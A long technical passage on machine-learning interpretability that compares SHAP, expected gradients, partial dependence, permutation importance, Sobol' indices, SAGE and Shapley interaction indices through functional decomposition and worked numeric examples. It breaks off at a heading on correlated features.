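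To find the source of the difference, we can substitute z₁ and z₂ and multiply out as in the proof. The methods treat only one term differently:

(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)² × z₁z₂².

SHAP divides this term equally between x₁ and x₂ because it contributes only when both features are present. Along the straight line, the term's slope is the coefficient times α² for z₁ and the coefficient times 2α² for z₂. Averaged over the line, α² and 2α² become ⅓ and ⅔, so expected gradients give x₂ twice as much as x₁. The coefficient averages 1 × 2 = 2 over the background, so x₁ gets 1 from this term under SHAP but only ⅔ under expected gradients, with the other ⅓ going to x₂.

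Deng and colleagues show that, in general, SHAP divides such a term equally among its features, while integrated gradients divides it in proportion to their powers. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for this model with any single baseline. Averaging them over the background gives the numbers in the table.

Dividing credit in proportion to the powers is appealing when the features are amounts of the same thing. Suppose a model cubes the sum of two features, and the first increases from 0 to 5 while the second increases from 0 to 1. The prediction rises from 0 to 216. Integrated gradients attributes 180 to the first feature and 36 to the second, the same 5:1 ratio as their increases, while SHAP attributes 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional division "a bit more principled".

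Integrated gradients depends on the scale we use for each feature. Suppose a model computes the price of a square plot of land as the price per square metre times the side length squared. If both features move from 0 to 1, the side length gets ⅔ of the credit. If we give the model the area instead of the side length, the area gets only ½, even though the prices are the same. SHAP gives ½ in both cases. Sun and Sundararajan note that the Shapley method is unaffected by any change of scale that preserves the order of the values. Integrated gradients is unaffected only by changes of unit and zero point, such as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP for tabular data where the choice between a feature and its logarithm is arbitrary.

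Neural networks are rarely multilinear, so we should expect the two methods to give somewhat different attributions. Feng and colleagues measured the differences by training networks on 10,000 simulated rows and comparing the attributions at 100 inputs, with a single baseline. The attributions differed slightly even when the true function was additive, because the network only approximated that function. The differences were larger when the function had interactions, but the researchers considered them acceptable. They tested only two artificial functions, with five and eight features, so the differences could be larger for a big network.

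The difference between integrated gradients and SHAP values can be large even for simple functions. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two features. When the features change from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the prediction rises by 1. Integrated gradients gives the first feature all the credit because it is the smaller one along the straight line between those points. SHAP gives each feature ½ because changing either one alone leaves the minimum at 0.

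### Trees and unrealistic inputs

An ordinary decision tree or random forest has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so expected gradients would assign zero to every feature, even if the prediction were far from the average. Feng and colleagues mention an attempt to extend integrated gradients to models with jumps, but it uses Shapley values at the jumps, so an analyst working with trees might as well use SHAP from the start.

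For models with useful slopes, the two methods also evaluate different inputs. SHAP takes some values from one row and the rest from another, which is how the walking-speed example produced someone who is 200 cm tall and weighs 48 kg. Expected gradients moves all the values the same fraction of the way from one row to the other. For example, someone halfway between person A (150 cm, 48 kg) and person E (200 cm, 100 kg) is 175 cm tall and weighs 74 kg, almost the same as person C.

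Blending works well here because heights and weights between those of two real people are usually realistic too. With other data, blends can be unrealistic. A blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure, and if the data form two separate clusters, the line between them crosses a region with no data. SHAP's inputs can be just as unrealistic, since they combine some pixels from one photograph with the rest from another.

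This difference matters most when a model makes odd predictions away from the data. Suppose we changed the model in the running example only near the point (2, −2), which is very unlikely when ρ = 0.9. The marginal SHAP values at (2, 2) would change, because SHAP combines x₁ = 2 with background values of x₂ near −2. Expected gradients would hardly change, because the lines from typical background rows to (2, 2) stay far from (2, −2).

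## How are the four methods related mathematically?

We can write any model as a constant plus main effects plus interactions. The four methods differ mainly in how they treat the interactions. Partial dependence leaves them out. SHAP divides each interaction equally among its features, and expected gradients also divides it among them, but not always equally. Permutation importance counts each interaction in full for every feature involved.

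### Splitting a model into parts

A functional decomposition writes the model as a sum:

f = f₀ + one part for each feature + one part for each pair + … + one part for all the features together.

Here f₀ is a constant, the main effect f_j depends only on feature j, the interaction f_jk depends only on features j and k, and so on.

Without a further rule, many such sums are possible. We could add 5 to one main effect and subtract it from another, or call the whole model one big interaction. Hiabu and colleagues settle the matter with marginal removal. For every set S of features, they require the parts that involve only features in S to add up to the partial dependence on S, which is the v(S) of marginal SHAP. Exactly one decomposition meets this requirement, and we can find it by working up from the smallest sets:

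1. Average the predictions over all the features. This gives the constant f₀.
2. For each feature, take its partial dependence and subtract the constant: f_j = v(j) − f₀.
3. For each pair, take the joint partial dependence and subtract the constant and both main effects: f_jk = v(j, k) − f_j − f_k − f₀.
4. Continue with larger sets, each time subtracting the parts of all the smaller sets inside.

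For the set of all features, v is f itself, so the parts add up to the model. In the running example, f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, there are four sets:

| Features in the set | Partial dependence | Smaller parts to subtract | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2ρ | None | 2ρ |
| x₁ | x₁ | 2ρ | x₁ − 2ρ |
| x₂ | x₂ | 2ρ | x₂ − 2ρ |
| Both | x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 2ρ | 2x₁x₂ + 2ρ |

The correlation only shifts the parts up or down. When ρ = 0, the main effects are x₁ and x₂, and the interaction is 2x₁x₂. At the input (2, 1) with ρ = 0.5, the constant is 1, the main effects are 1 and 0, and the interaction is 5, which add up to the prediction of 7.

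Game theorists call these parts Harsanyi dividends. In Ann and Ben's game, they are the payments of 10, 20 and 20 in the simple games.

Laberge and colleagues show that if the model can be written without a certain interaction, the corresponding part of the decomposition is zero, and if the model ignores a feature, every part that contains that feature is zero. Conditional removal can produce interactions that the model doesn't have. For the model x₁ + x₂, where the two features have correlation ρ, it produces an interaction of −ρ(x₁ + x₂).

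The number of parts doubles with each added feature, so 20 features give more than a million. But many of them may be zero. For example, a decision tree that splits on three features can't contain an interaction among four. Hiabu and colleagues describe a model with two trees, one splitting on two features and the other on three different ones. Decomposing the whole model at once takes 31 averages, but decomposing each tree separately takes 10 and gives the same parts.

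### How each method adds up the parts

Rearranging step 2 shows that the partial dependence plot for feature j is f₀ + f_j, the constant plus the main effect.

For marginal SHAP, v(S) is the sum of the parts f_T for all groups T inside S. Each part therefore works like one of the simple games in Shapley's proof, and each feature in T gets f_T/|T|, where |T| is the number of features in T. The SHAP value of feature j is the sum of these shares over all the groups that contain j.

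One variant of permutation importance averages the predictions over feature j, holding all the other features fixed, before computing the loss. This average contains exactly the parts of the prediction that don't involve j, so subtracting it from the original prediction leaves the sum of all the parts that do, each counted in full. If the loss is squared error and the model is the true conditional mean, this variant equals the average square of that difference.

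Hiabu and colleagues proved the results for partial dependence and SHAP, and Laberge and colleagues added permutation importance:

| Method | For one input | Global score |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | f₀ + f_j | Variance of f_j |
| Marginal SHAP | Sum of f_T/\|T\| over all groups T that contain j | Average square of this sum |
| Permutation importance, averaging predictions first | Sum of f_T over all groups T that contain j | Average square of this sum |
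| Ordinary permutation importance | The same sum, minus its value after shuffling | Average square of this difference |

For x₁ at the input (2, 1) with ρ = 0.5, the partial dependence is 1 + 1 = 2. The SHAP value is 1 + 5/2 = 3.5, as we found earlier from the Shapley formula. Counting the interaction in full gives 1 + 5 = 6.

A model with three features shows the different weights more clearly. Fumagalli and colleagues use f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with independent features that have mean zero, so that each term is one part of the decomposition. At the input (2, 1, 3), the two interactions are 2 and 6:

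| Feature | Main effect only | Equal shares (SHAP) | All interactions in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 |
| x₃ | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Sum | 6 | 14 | 28 |

Only the SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction, 14, and the average prediction, 0. The main effects leave out the interactions, and the last column includes the first interaction twice and the second three times. The top feature also changes, from x₃ in the first column to x₁ in the last.

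### Dividing the variance

When the features are independent, averaging a main effect or interaction over any one of its features gives zero. For any two of these parts, one contains a feature that the other lacks, so averaging their product over that feature also gives zero. The parts are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the predictions. In the running example with ρ = 0, that variance is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

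Statisticians call this a functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, and use it to study how uncertain inputs affect the output of computer simulations. Two common measures of a feature's effect are its first-order and total Sobol' indices. The first-order index is the share of the variance that comes from the feature's main effect, and the total index also includes the share from all of its interactions. For x₁, these are 1/6 and 5/6.

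The first-order indices of x₁ and x₂ add up to 1/3, and their total indices add up to 5/3. Song, Nelson and Staum explain in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* that analysts often report both kinds of index because neither deals adequately with interactions. The statistician Art Owen proposed applying the Shapley value to the variance instead. In this game, the reward of a group of features is the variance it explains, which is the variance of the average prediction given those features. A feature's Shapley value in this game is called its Shapley effect.

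Each interaction's variance counts only when all of its features are known, so those features share it equally. For x₁, this gives 1 + 4/2 = 3.

We can now compare all the global scores of x₁ at ρ = 0. In the second column, V is the variance of one part and |T| is the number of features in it:

| Score | What each part contributes | Score of x₁ | Sum for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the partial dependence plot | V for the main effect, 0 for interactions | 1 | 2 |
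| Mean squared SHAP value | V/\|T\|² | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley effect | V/\|T\| | 3 | 6 |
| Total effect variance | V | 5 | 10 |
| Ordinary permutation importance | 2V | 10 | 20 |

Only the Shapley effects add up to the variance of 6. They differ from mean squared SHAP values, which are easy to confuse with them because both use the Shapley formula. SHAP first halves the interaction itself, so squaring the result leaves a quarter of the interaction's variance, whereas the Shapley effect gives each feature half of that variance. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) trace such differences to the choice of value function, which explains one prediction if it is tied to one input and measures importance over the whole dataset if it is based on variance.

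Owen also proved that when the features are independent, a feature's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order effect and its total effect. This is because all three count the main effect in full, but the first-order effect gives each interaction a weight of 0, the Shapley effect gives it 1/|T|, and the total effect gives it 1, as the table shows. The first-order and total effects are useful bounds because they are easier to compute. If a feature's total effect is close to zero, its Shapley effect must be too, and a large first-order effect is enough to show that the feature is important.

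### Shapley effects with correlated features

With correlated features, the variances of the parts no longer add up to the total variance. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, recommend keeping the Shapley effect. The variance explained by a group of features still makes sense under conditional removal. Dividing it by the total variance gives a number between 0 and 1, which *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) calls a closed Sobol' index. The Shapley effects still add up to the total variance, and none is negative because learning another feature never reduces the variance explained.

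Owen's ordering can fail, however, when the inputs are correlated. For the model x₁ + x₂ with ρ = 0.5, the variance is 3. Knowing x₁ alone explains 2.25 of it, because x₁ also helps predict x₂. If we already know x₂, learning x₁ explains only another 0.75. The first-order effect (2.25) is therefore larger than the total effect (0.75), and the Shapley effect is their average, 1.5.

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) mentions two other drawbacks. Shapley effects can't distinguish an interaction from a correlation, and they can be positive for a feature that has no effect on the output. For example, if the model is just x₁ and ρ = 0.9, the unused feature x₂ gets about 40% of the variance. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether we want to describe the model or the information in the data.

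### SAGE, the Shapley version of permutation importance

We can also apply the Shapley value to the model's loss. Covert, Lundberg and Lee did this in 2020 with SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). The reward of a group of features is how much the loss falls when the model uses them, compared with always predicting the average.

Suppose the outcomes in the running example are the model's predictions plus noise, and ρ = 0. Under squared error, knowing both features reduces the loss by 6, while knowing either one alone reduces it by 1. Adding x₁ therefore reduces the loss by 1 if it is added first and by 5 if it is added second. Its SAGE value is the average, 3. Permutation importance, in the variant that averages predictions first, uses only the case where x₁ is added last, so it gives 5.

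The SAGE value of 3 is the same as the Shapley effect. This holds in general for squared error if the features are independent and the model is the true conditional mean. For a model with errors, the two can have opposite signs. If we add a term 3x₃ that is unrelated to the outcomes, it adds 9 to both the variance of the predictions and the loss, so x₃ has a Shapley effect of 9 and a SAGE value of −9.

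Averaging improvements over all orders is much older than SAGE. Owen and Prieur describe a method from 1980 that divides R², the share of the variance that a linear regression explains, among its predictors. For each predictor, it averages the increase in R² when that predictor joins the regression. The 1980 method requires fitting a new regression for every group of predictors, while SAGE keeps one fitted model and removes features from it.

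Covert and colleagues defined SAGE with conditional removal, but in practice analysts use marginal removal, as they do for SHAP. This can produce strange results when the model is given only a few features. Fumagalli and colleagues trained a neural network to predict house prices in California and found that giving it only the latitude, or only the longitude, made its predictions worse than giving it no features. Giving it both greatly improved the predictions. Marginal removal combines the latitude of one house with the longitudes of others, and some of those points are in the Pacific. SAGE includes these poor predictions in its average, but permutation importance doesn't, since it removes only one feature at a time.

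### One grid for many methods

Fumagalli and colleagues combine all these distinctions in one framework. An analyst chooses how to remove features (baseline, marginal or conditional), what to measure (one prediction, the variance of the predictions, or the risk, or expected loss), and how much of a feature's interactions to include. A pure effect includes none of them, a partial effect an equal share of each, and a full effect all of them.

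| What we measure | Pure effect | Partial effect | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | Partial dependence, after subtracting the average prediction | SHAP, expected gradients | Change in the prediction when we remove one feature |
| Variance of the predictions | First-order Sobol' index | Shapley effect | Total Sobol' index |
| Risk | Reduction in loss from one feature alone | SAGE | Permutation importance |

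Each cell has three versions, one for each kind of removal. Partial dependence and permutation importance both use marginal removal, while SHAP exists in all three versions. Occlusion covers up part of an image and records the change in the prediction. It measures a full effect with baseline removal.

To see how much the choices matter, we can compute the effect of x₁ on one prediction of the running example. The input is (2, 1), the correlation is 0.5, and the baseline is (0, 0):

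| Removal | Pure effect | Partial effect | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Marginal | 1 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Conditional | 6 | 5.25 | 4.5 |

All nine numbers are correct, but they measure different things. With conditional removal, the effect falls from left to right because x₂ already carries some of the information in x₁.

The choice between pure and partial effects can change the sign of the result. Fumagalli and colleagues measured how each word in "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" affected a language model's sentiment score. On its own, "but" lowered the score, so its pure effect was negative. Its partial effect was positive because it also included the word's positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable".

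The amount of computation also depends on the cell. A pure effect needs only v(j) and v of the empty set, and a full effect needs only v of all the features and v of all except j. An exact partial effect needs v for every group of features, which is why far more research goes into estimating SHAP values than into estimating partial dependence.

The framework also covers interactions between features. For example, the numerator of the H-statistic is the variance of the pure interaction f_jk.

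Some common methods don't fit neatly into the grid. The grid uses the variant of permutation importance that averages predictions first, not the ordinary score. The usual ranking by mean absolute SHAP value summarises the first row but isn't a Shapley value of either the variance or the risk. Fumagalli and colleagues classify TreeSHAP as conditional, but its path-dependent version mixes marginal and conditional averages.

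### Where expected gradients fits

Expected gradients doesn't remove features, so we need another way to connect it to the decomposition. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses a Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth model as a sum of terms around a baseline b. Each term is a number times powers of the features' differences from their baseline values, such as 5(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)². Terms that contain more than one feature are Taylor interactions.

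If we set a feature back to its baseline value, its distance becomes zero, and so does every Taylor term that contains it. The terms that contain exactly the features in T therefore add up to the part for T in the decomposition with baseline removal.

Integrated gradients and SHAP both assign a single-feature term entirely to that feature. SHAP divides a term with several features equally among them, while integrated gradients divides it in proportion to their exponents.

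An interaction can contain several such terms. Take f = x₁x₂² + x₁²x₂ with a baseline of zero. At the input (1, 2), the terms are 4 and 2, which makes an interaction of 6:

| Method | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 4/3 + 4/3 = 2.67 | 8/3 + 2/3 = 3.33 |

At the input (1, 1), both methods would give each feature half. So integrated gradients has no fixed weight for an interaction as a whole. To calculate integrated gradients, we need to know the terms inside each part of the decomposition as well as the parts themselves.

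Expected gradients averages these results over baselines from the background distribution. Averaging the baseline decompositions in the same way gives the marginal decomposition. This is why Fumagalli and colleagues put expected gradients in the same cell as marginal SHAP, although expected gradients need not split an interaction equally among its features. In the running example, the interaction for a single baseline is 2(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), which averages to 2x₁x₂ + 2ρ, as in the first table of this section.

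Deng and colleagues propose three principles for dividing up a prediction. A feature should get all of its own effect, only the features in an interaction should get credit for it, and their shares should add up to the whole interaction. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy all three. Occlusion violates the third because it gives every feature in an interaction credit for all of it. The principles rule out some methods but don't determine whether to divide an interaction equally or according to the features' powers.

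The Taylor argument requires a smooth model. Many neural networks use ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero, so they lack the Taylor expansion the argument needs. Deng and colleagues suggest analysing a smoothed version of the network. Expected gradients still works on the original network, but the division by powers describes only roughly what it does there.

### When do the methods agree?

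If feature j has no interactions in the model, its main effect, f_j, is the only part of the model that contains it, so there are no interaction terms for the methods to treat differently. Partial dependence (minus the average prediction), marginal SHAP and the full marginal effect then all equal f_j at every input, as does expected gradients if the model is smooth. This holds even if the other features interact with each other and all the features are correlated.

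The other kinds of removal need further conditions:

| Condition | What agrees |
|---|---|
| Independent features | Marginal and conditional removal |
| Linear model, with the baseline at the feature means | Baseline and marginal removal |
| Multilinear model and independent features, with the baseline at the feature means | All three kinds of removal |
| Multilinear model | Expected gradients and marginal SHAP |

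Baseline and marginal removal can give different effects even when the model is additive. Fumagalli and colleagues give an example with the term x₂², where x₂ has mean 0 and variance 1. At x₂ = 1, the effect of x₂ is 1 under baseline removal with a baseline of 0, but 0 under marginal removal, because x₂² equals its average of 1.

All the prediction-based methods agree if the model is linear, the features are independent and any fixed baseline is at the means. Each method then gives feature j its coefficient times x_j minus its mean, or β_j(x_j − E[x_j]). Under the weaker condition in the third row of the table, the three versions of SHAP agree with each other, but SHAP still differs from partial dependence if the model contains interactions.

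If the model is additive, the variance of a feature's partial dependence plot equals its mean squared SHAP value, even when the features are correlated. If the model is also the true conditional mean, the variant of permutation importance that averages predictions first gives the same number, and ordinary permutation importance is twice as large. Without the interaction in the running example, x₁ would score 1 on the first three measures and 2 on ordinary permutation importance. Ranking features by mean *absolute* SHAP value could still give a different order.

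The methods can agree at one input even when the model has interactions. When ρ = 0, for example, the interaction 2x₁x₂ is zero at (1, 0), so all the methods give x₁ an effect of 1 there. We therefore have to compare them over many inputs. Laberge and colleagues show that with independent features, the average squared gap between partial dependence and SHAP, summed over the features, equals the sum of V/|T| over all the interactions. In the running example, this is 4/2 = 2. The total is zero only if every interaction is zero, so it measures how strongly the features interact.

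## Why do the methods disagree when features interact?

As the previous section showed, partial dependence (minus the average prediction), marginal SHAP and the full marginal effect agree if the model has no interactions. So if any two of them disagree about a prediction, the model must contain an interaction. Laberge and colleagues proved this and worked out how much an interaction makes the methods disagree.

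### What a disagreement proves

All three methods count a feature's main effect once, so only interactions remain when we subtract one method's result from another's. For independent features, each interaction adds its variance divided by |T|, its number of features, to the total squared gap between partial dependence and SHAP. The other two pairs of methods have different weights:

| Methods compared | Weight | 2 features | 3 features | 10 features |
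|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence and SHAP | 1/\|T\| | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| SHAP and full effect | (\|T\| − 1)²/\|T\| | 0.5 | 1.33 | 8.1 |
| Partial dependence and full effect | \|T\| | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The interaction in the running example has variance 4, so the three disagreements are 2, 2 and 8. When an interaction involves many features, SHAP assigns each of them only a small share, so it stays close to partial dependence. The full effect differs more from both because it counts the whole interaction for every feature.

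Laberge and colleagues studied a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The feature that marks working days ranked second in permutation importance and fourth in SHAP, but had no importance according to partial dependence. Predicted demand peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. A working day therefore raises the prediction at some hours and lowers it at others, and these effects cancel out when partial dependence averages over all hours.

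An interaction in the model isn't always a sign of one in the data. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) compared four kinds of classifier on four datasets. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the outcomes of similar training rows, had very strong interactions but tended to be less accurate than a model with none.

The result covers the size of the differences but not feature rankings, for which Laberge and colleagues consider guarantees extremely difficult to obtain. Rankings can differ even for an additive model, because mean absolute SHAP values give less weight to rare, large effects than the variances of partial dependence plots do.

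The result also doesn't cover permutation importance computed from real outcomes, because Laberge and colleagues assume that the model is correct apart from random noise. A model's errors can cause disagreements even without interactions. For example, the useless term 3x₃ earlier shifted the predictions but had a permutation importance of zero.

Finally, all the methods must use marginal removal, because conditional removal can produce interactions that the model doesn't have. More generally, Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share a value function, a baseline and a distribution of replacement values.

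### One model, two rankings

Interactions can also reverse a ranking. Take the model

f = x₃ + 1.5x₁x₂,

where the features are independent standard normal variables. The main effect of x₃ has variance 1, the interaction has variance 2.25, and x₁ and x₂ have no main effects. By symmetry, x₂ always gets the same score as x₁.

| Score | x₁ | x₃ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the partial dependence plot | 0 | 1 | How much does the average prediction change if we give everyone the same value of this feature? |
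| Mean squared SHAP value | 0.56 | 1 | How large is the feature's share of a typical prediction? |
| Shapley effect | 1.125 | 1 | How much of the variance belongs to the feature if the shares must add up? |
| Total effect variance | 2.25 | 1 | How much accuracy would we lose without the feature, if the model is correct? |

The first two scores rank x₃ first, and the last two rank x₁ first. Both rankings are correct, but they suit different purposes. Setting x₁ to 2 for everyone leaves the average prediction at zero, so someone who can change only one feature across the population should choose x₃. But someone worried about losing a measurement should protect x₁ or x₂ before x₃.

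If we could keep only one feature, x₃ would be the best choice, because x₁ and x₂ are useless without each other. It is also the best one to drop, because dropping it raises squared error by 1, while dropping x₁ or x₂ raises it by 2.25. We therefore can't use a single list of "important features" to make both choices.

The rankings depend on how strong the interaction is. If we vary the interaction coefficient from its value of 1.5, x₁ overtakes x₃ in total effect variance at 1, in the Shapley effect at about 1.41, in mean squared SHAP value at 2, and in mean absolute SHAP value, which is commonly used for ranking, at about 2.5. The partial dependence plot for x₁ stays flat however large the coefficient is.

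The inequality between first-order effects, Shapley effects and total effects still holds here (0, 1.125 and 2.25 for x₁). It orders the three scores of each feature, but the ranking of features can still change from one score to another. Feature x₃ scores 1 in the first, third and fourth rows because it has no interactions, so x₁ ranks below it on first-order effects and above it on the other two.

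### A SHAP value of zero

A main effect and an interaction can also cancel within one SHAP value. Hiabu and colleagues show this with the running example, f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with a correlation of 0.3. At the input (1, −0.7), the prediction is −1.1 and the average prediction is 0.6, which leaves −1.7 to divide:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 0.4 | −1.3 |
| Half of the interaction | −0.4 | −0.4 |
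| SHAP value | 0 | −1.7 |

The SHAP value of x₁ is zero, but the model still responds to x₁ here. With x₂ at −0.7, raising x₁ by one unit lowers the prediction by 0.4. With two features, the SHAP value is the average of the pure effect of x₁, which is 0.4, and its full effect, which is −0.4.

The SHAP value of x₁ is zero at this input and every other input on the curve x₁(1 + x₂) = 0.3, and it is close to zero near the curve. The null player property guarantees that a feature the model doesn't use gets a value of zero, but the model may still use a feature whose value is zero.

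Plotting the SHAP values of x₁ for many inputs would show that the feature matters. Hiabu and colleagues reply that this doesn't help the person whose own explanation contains the misleading zero. They add that the same cancellation lowers the global score based on mean absolute SHAP values, and they suggest taking the absolute value of each part before adding up the shares. In the running example without correlation, this raises the score of x₁ from 0.93 to 1.43.

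*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) proposes showing the pure and full effects side by side and labelling how they differ. For example, a feature is "amplified" if the other features strengthen its effect and "reversed" if they change its sign. x₁ would count as reversed at (1, −0.7).

Oh tested the labels on random forests for four real datasets, keeping only feature effects with a clear label. Among pairs of effects with almost the same SHAP value, about half (45–57%) had different labels. Similar SHAP values are therefore weak evidence that two features play similar roles.

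### A word that changes sign

If an interaction is stronger than the main effect, it can reverse the sign of a SHAP value instead of cancelling it. This happened to the word "but" in a film review that Fumagalli and colleagues analysed, where the word's pure effect was negative and its SHAP value was positive. The review scored 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, against a baseline of 0.54.

The full effect of "but" is positive too, so removing it from the complete sentence would lower the score. That makes sense, since readers give less weight to a complaint when "but" follows it.

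Both signs are correct, because the negative one describes the effect of "but" alone on the model's output and the positive one describes its effect in this review. Someone who wants to know why this review received a high score needs the positive sign, which doesn't show that "but" is a positive word for the model in general.

### Is equal sharing arbitrary?

The SHAP values in these examples depend on the rule that features share an interaction equally. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* criticises this rule using a model that multiplies independent features with mean zero. If any feature is unknown, the average prediction is zero, so every feature gets the same share whatever its value. For x₁x₂x₃ at the input (3, 1, 0.5), the prediction is 1.5 and each feature gets 0.5.

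The paper traces the problem to the linearity property. Without it, we could use a cruder rule that gives nothing to features with no effect and divides the prediction equally among the rest. For the model 5x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with both means at zero, this rule would give each feature 3, although x₁ contributes 5 and x₂ contributes 1. Linearity prevents this error for additive models. But the paper argues that for models such as the product, Shapley values are as uninformative as the crude rule is for additive ones.

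The strength of this objection depends on what we want to know. If we want to know which small change would affect the prediction most, equal shares hide the fact that raising x₃ by 0.1 increases the product from 1.5 to 1.8, while raising x₁ by 0.1 increases it only to 1.55. But if we want to know how much the prediction would change without a given feature, equal shares are reasonable, because replacing any one of the three by its mean brings the prediction to zero.

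Other rules divide interactions unequally. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, consider a loan applicant who opens a checking account and clears a poor credit history. They argue that if the two changes reinforce each other only after the account is open, the account deserves more than half of the joint gain. Their method divides each change into small steps and gives credit according to how the interaction grows along the way. On a German credit dataset, the method changed the ranking of the features for 12.3% of the applicants.

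As the steps get smaller, the shares approach those of integrated gradients, which depend on how the features are scaled. The method replaces one convention with another, and the new one may be better if the path between the two inputs has a real meaning.

We can also divide the interaction's variance unequally. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) builds on a rule that, for two features, divides the total variance in proportion to their total effects. For 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ with independent standard normal features, the variance is 14 and the total effects are 13 and 5. The proportional rule gives x₁ about 10.1 and x₂ about 3.9, whereas their Shapley effects are 11 and 3. Both divisions add up to 14, and the model's formula doesn't make either one correct.

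Any method that gives each feature one number, and requires the numbers to add up to the prediction, needs a convention for dividing interactions among the features. Equal sharing is one such convention, as its critics rightly say.

### Reporting interactions separately

We can avoid dividing an interaction by reporting it as a separate number. The Shapley interaction index does this for a pair of features i and j. For each group S of the other features, it measures how much the pair adds beyond what the two features add separately:

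v(S, i and j) − v(S and i) − v(S and j) + v(S).

The index then averages this over all groups S, giving every group size the same total weight, as the Shapley value does. Under marginal removal, the index is zero if the model has no interaction that includes both features.

Bordt and von Luxburg extend this to larger sets with n-Shapley values, which give a number to every set of up to n features. The numbers still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. When n = 1, they are the ordinary SHAP values, and when n equals the number of features, they are the parts of the functional decomposition.

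The model from the previous section, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, has independent features with mean zero. At the input (2, 1, 3), it predicts 14. The table also includes the Shapley-Taylor index, which keeps the main effects unchanged and divides each interaction among three or more features equally among its pairs of features.

| Explanation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ and x₂ | x₁ and x₃ | x₂ and x₃ | All three |
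|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 5 | 4 | 5 | | | | |
| n-Shapley values, n = 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | |
| Every part | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Every row adds up to 14. The two middle rows differ because their methods must divide the three-way interaction of 6 among smaller sets. Both assign a nonzero value to the pair x₁ and x₃, although the formula has no term for that pair alone. The 2-Shapley value of x₂ is zero, although its main effect is 1. Stopping at pairs therefore removes the need to split pairwise interactions, but not three-way ones.

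The problem disappears if the explanation includes interactions of every order present in the model. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if no interaction involves more than n features, then with marginal removal the n-Shapley values equal the parts of the decomposition, even for correlated features. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the same values. In the running example, pairs are enough. At (1, −0.7), the explanation would show 0.4 for x₁, −1.3 for x₂ and −0.8 for their interaction, so a reader could see that x₁ matters.

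A complete list of a prediction's parts can be very long, however. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, computed all the parts of one bicycle-rental prediction with ten features and found 751 non-zero terms. Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate. With enough samples, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but they could only detect a seven-way one. With too few samples, spurious interactions among fewer features appeared.

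Even an exact interaction value can be hard to interpret. Oh compares two models with two independent features, each of which is equally likely to be high or low. The first model returns 1 if either feature is high, and the second returns 1 only if both are:

| Model and input | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough, both high | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
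| Both needed, only x₁ high | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In both cases, x₁ adds nothing in context, because x₂ already provides the same effect in the first and suppresses the effect of x₁ in the second. The main effect of x₁ and the interaction are the same in both cases; only the main effect of x₂ differs. An interaction therefore needs to appear alongside the main effects of all its features.

Xu and colleagues propose a compromise that divides the features into groups and gives each group one number. Their algorithm searches for groups whose separate effects add up closely to the prediction, and it penalizes large groups. For the bicycle prediction, SHAP attributed higher demand to winter and humidity and lower demand to a medium temperature, which seems odd. The grouped explanation put these three features together, since the day was dry and warm for winter. A second group contained the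 other main reason, a Saturday with little wind.

This is much easier to read than 751 numbers, but each feature can belong to only one group. If x₁ interacts separately with x₂ and x₃, the algorithm has to either put all three features in one group or leave out one of the interactions. The grouping works best when the model's interactions form separate clusters.

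## What goes wrong when features are correlated?

Correlated features cause two problems. First, marginal removal makes a model extrapolate, so its predictions can be badly wrong. Second, even if a model is right everywhere, it isn't obvious how much credit to give a feature when another one carries almost the same information. Conditional removal prevents the first problem but makes the second hard to avoid.

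### Why shuffling misleads flexible models

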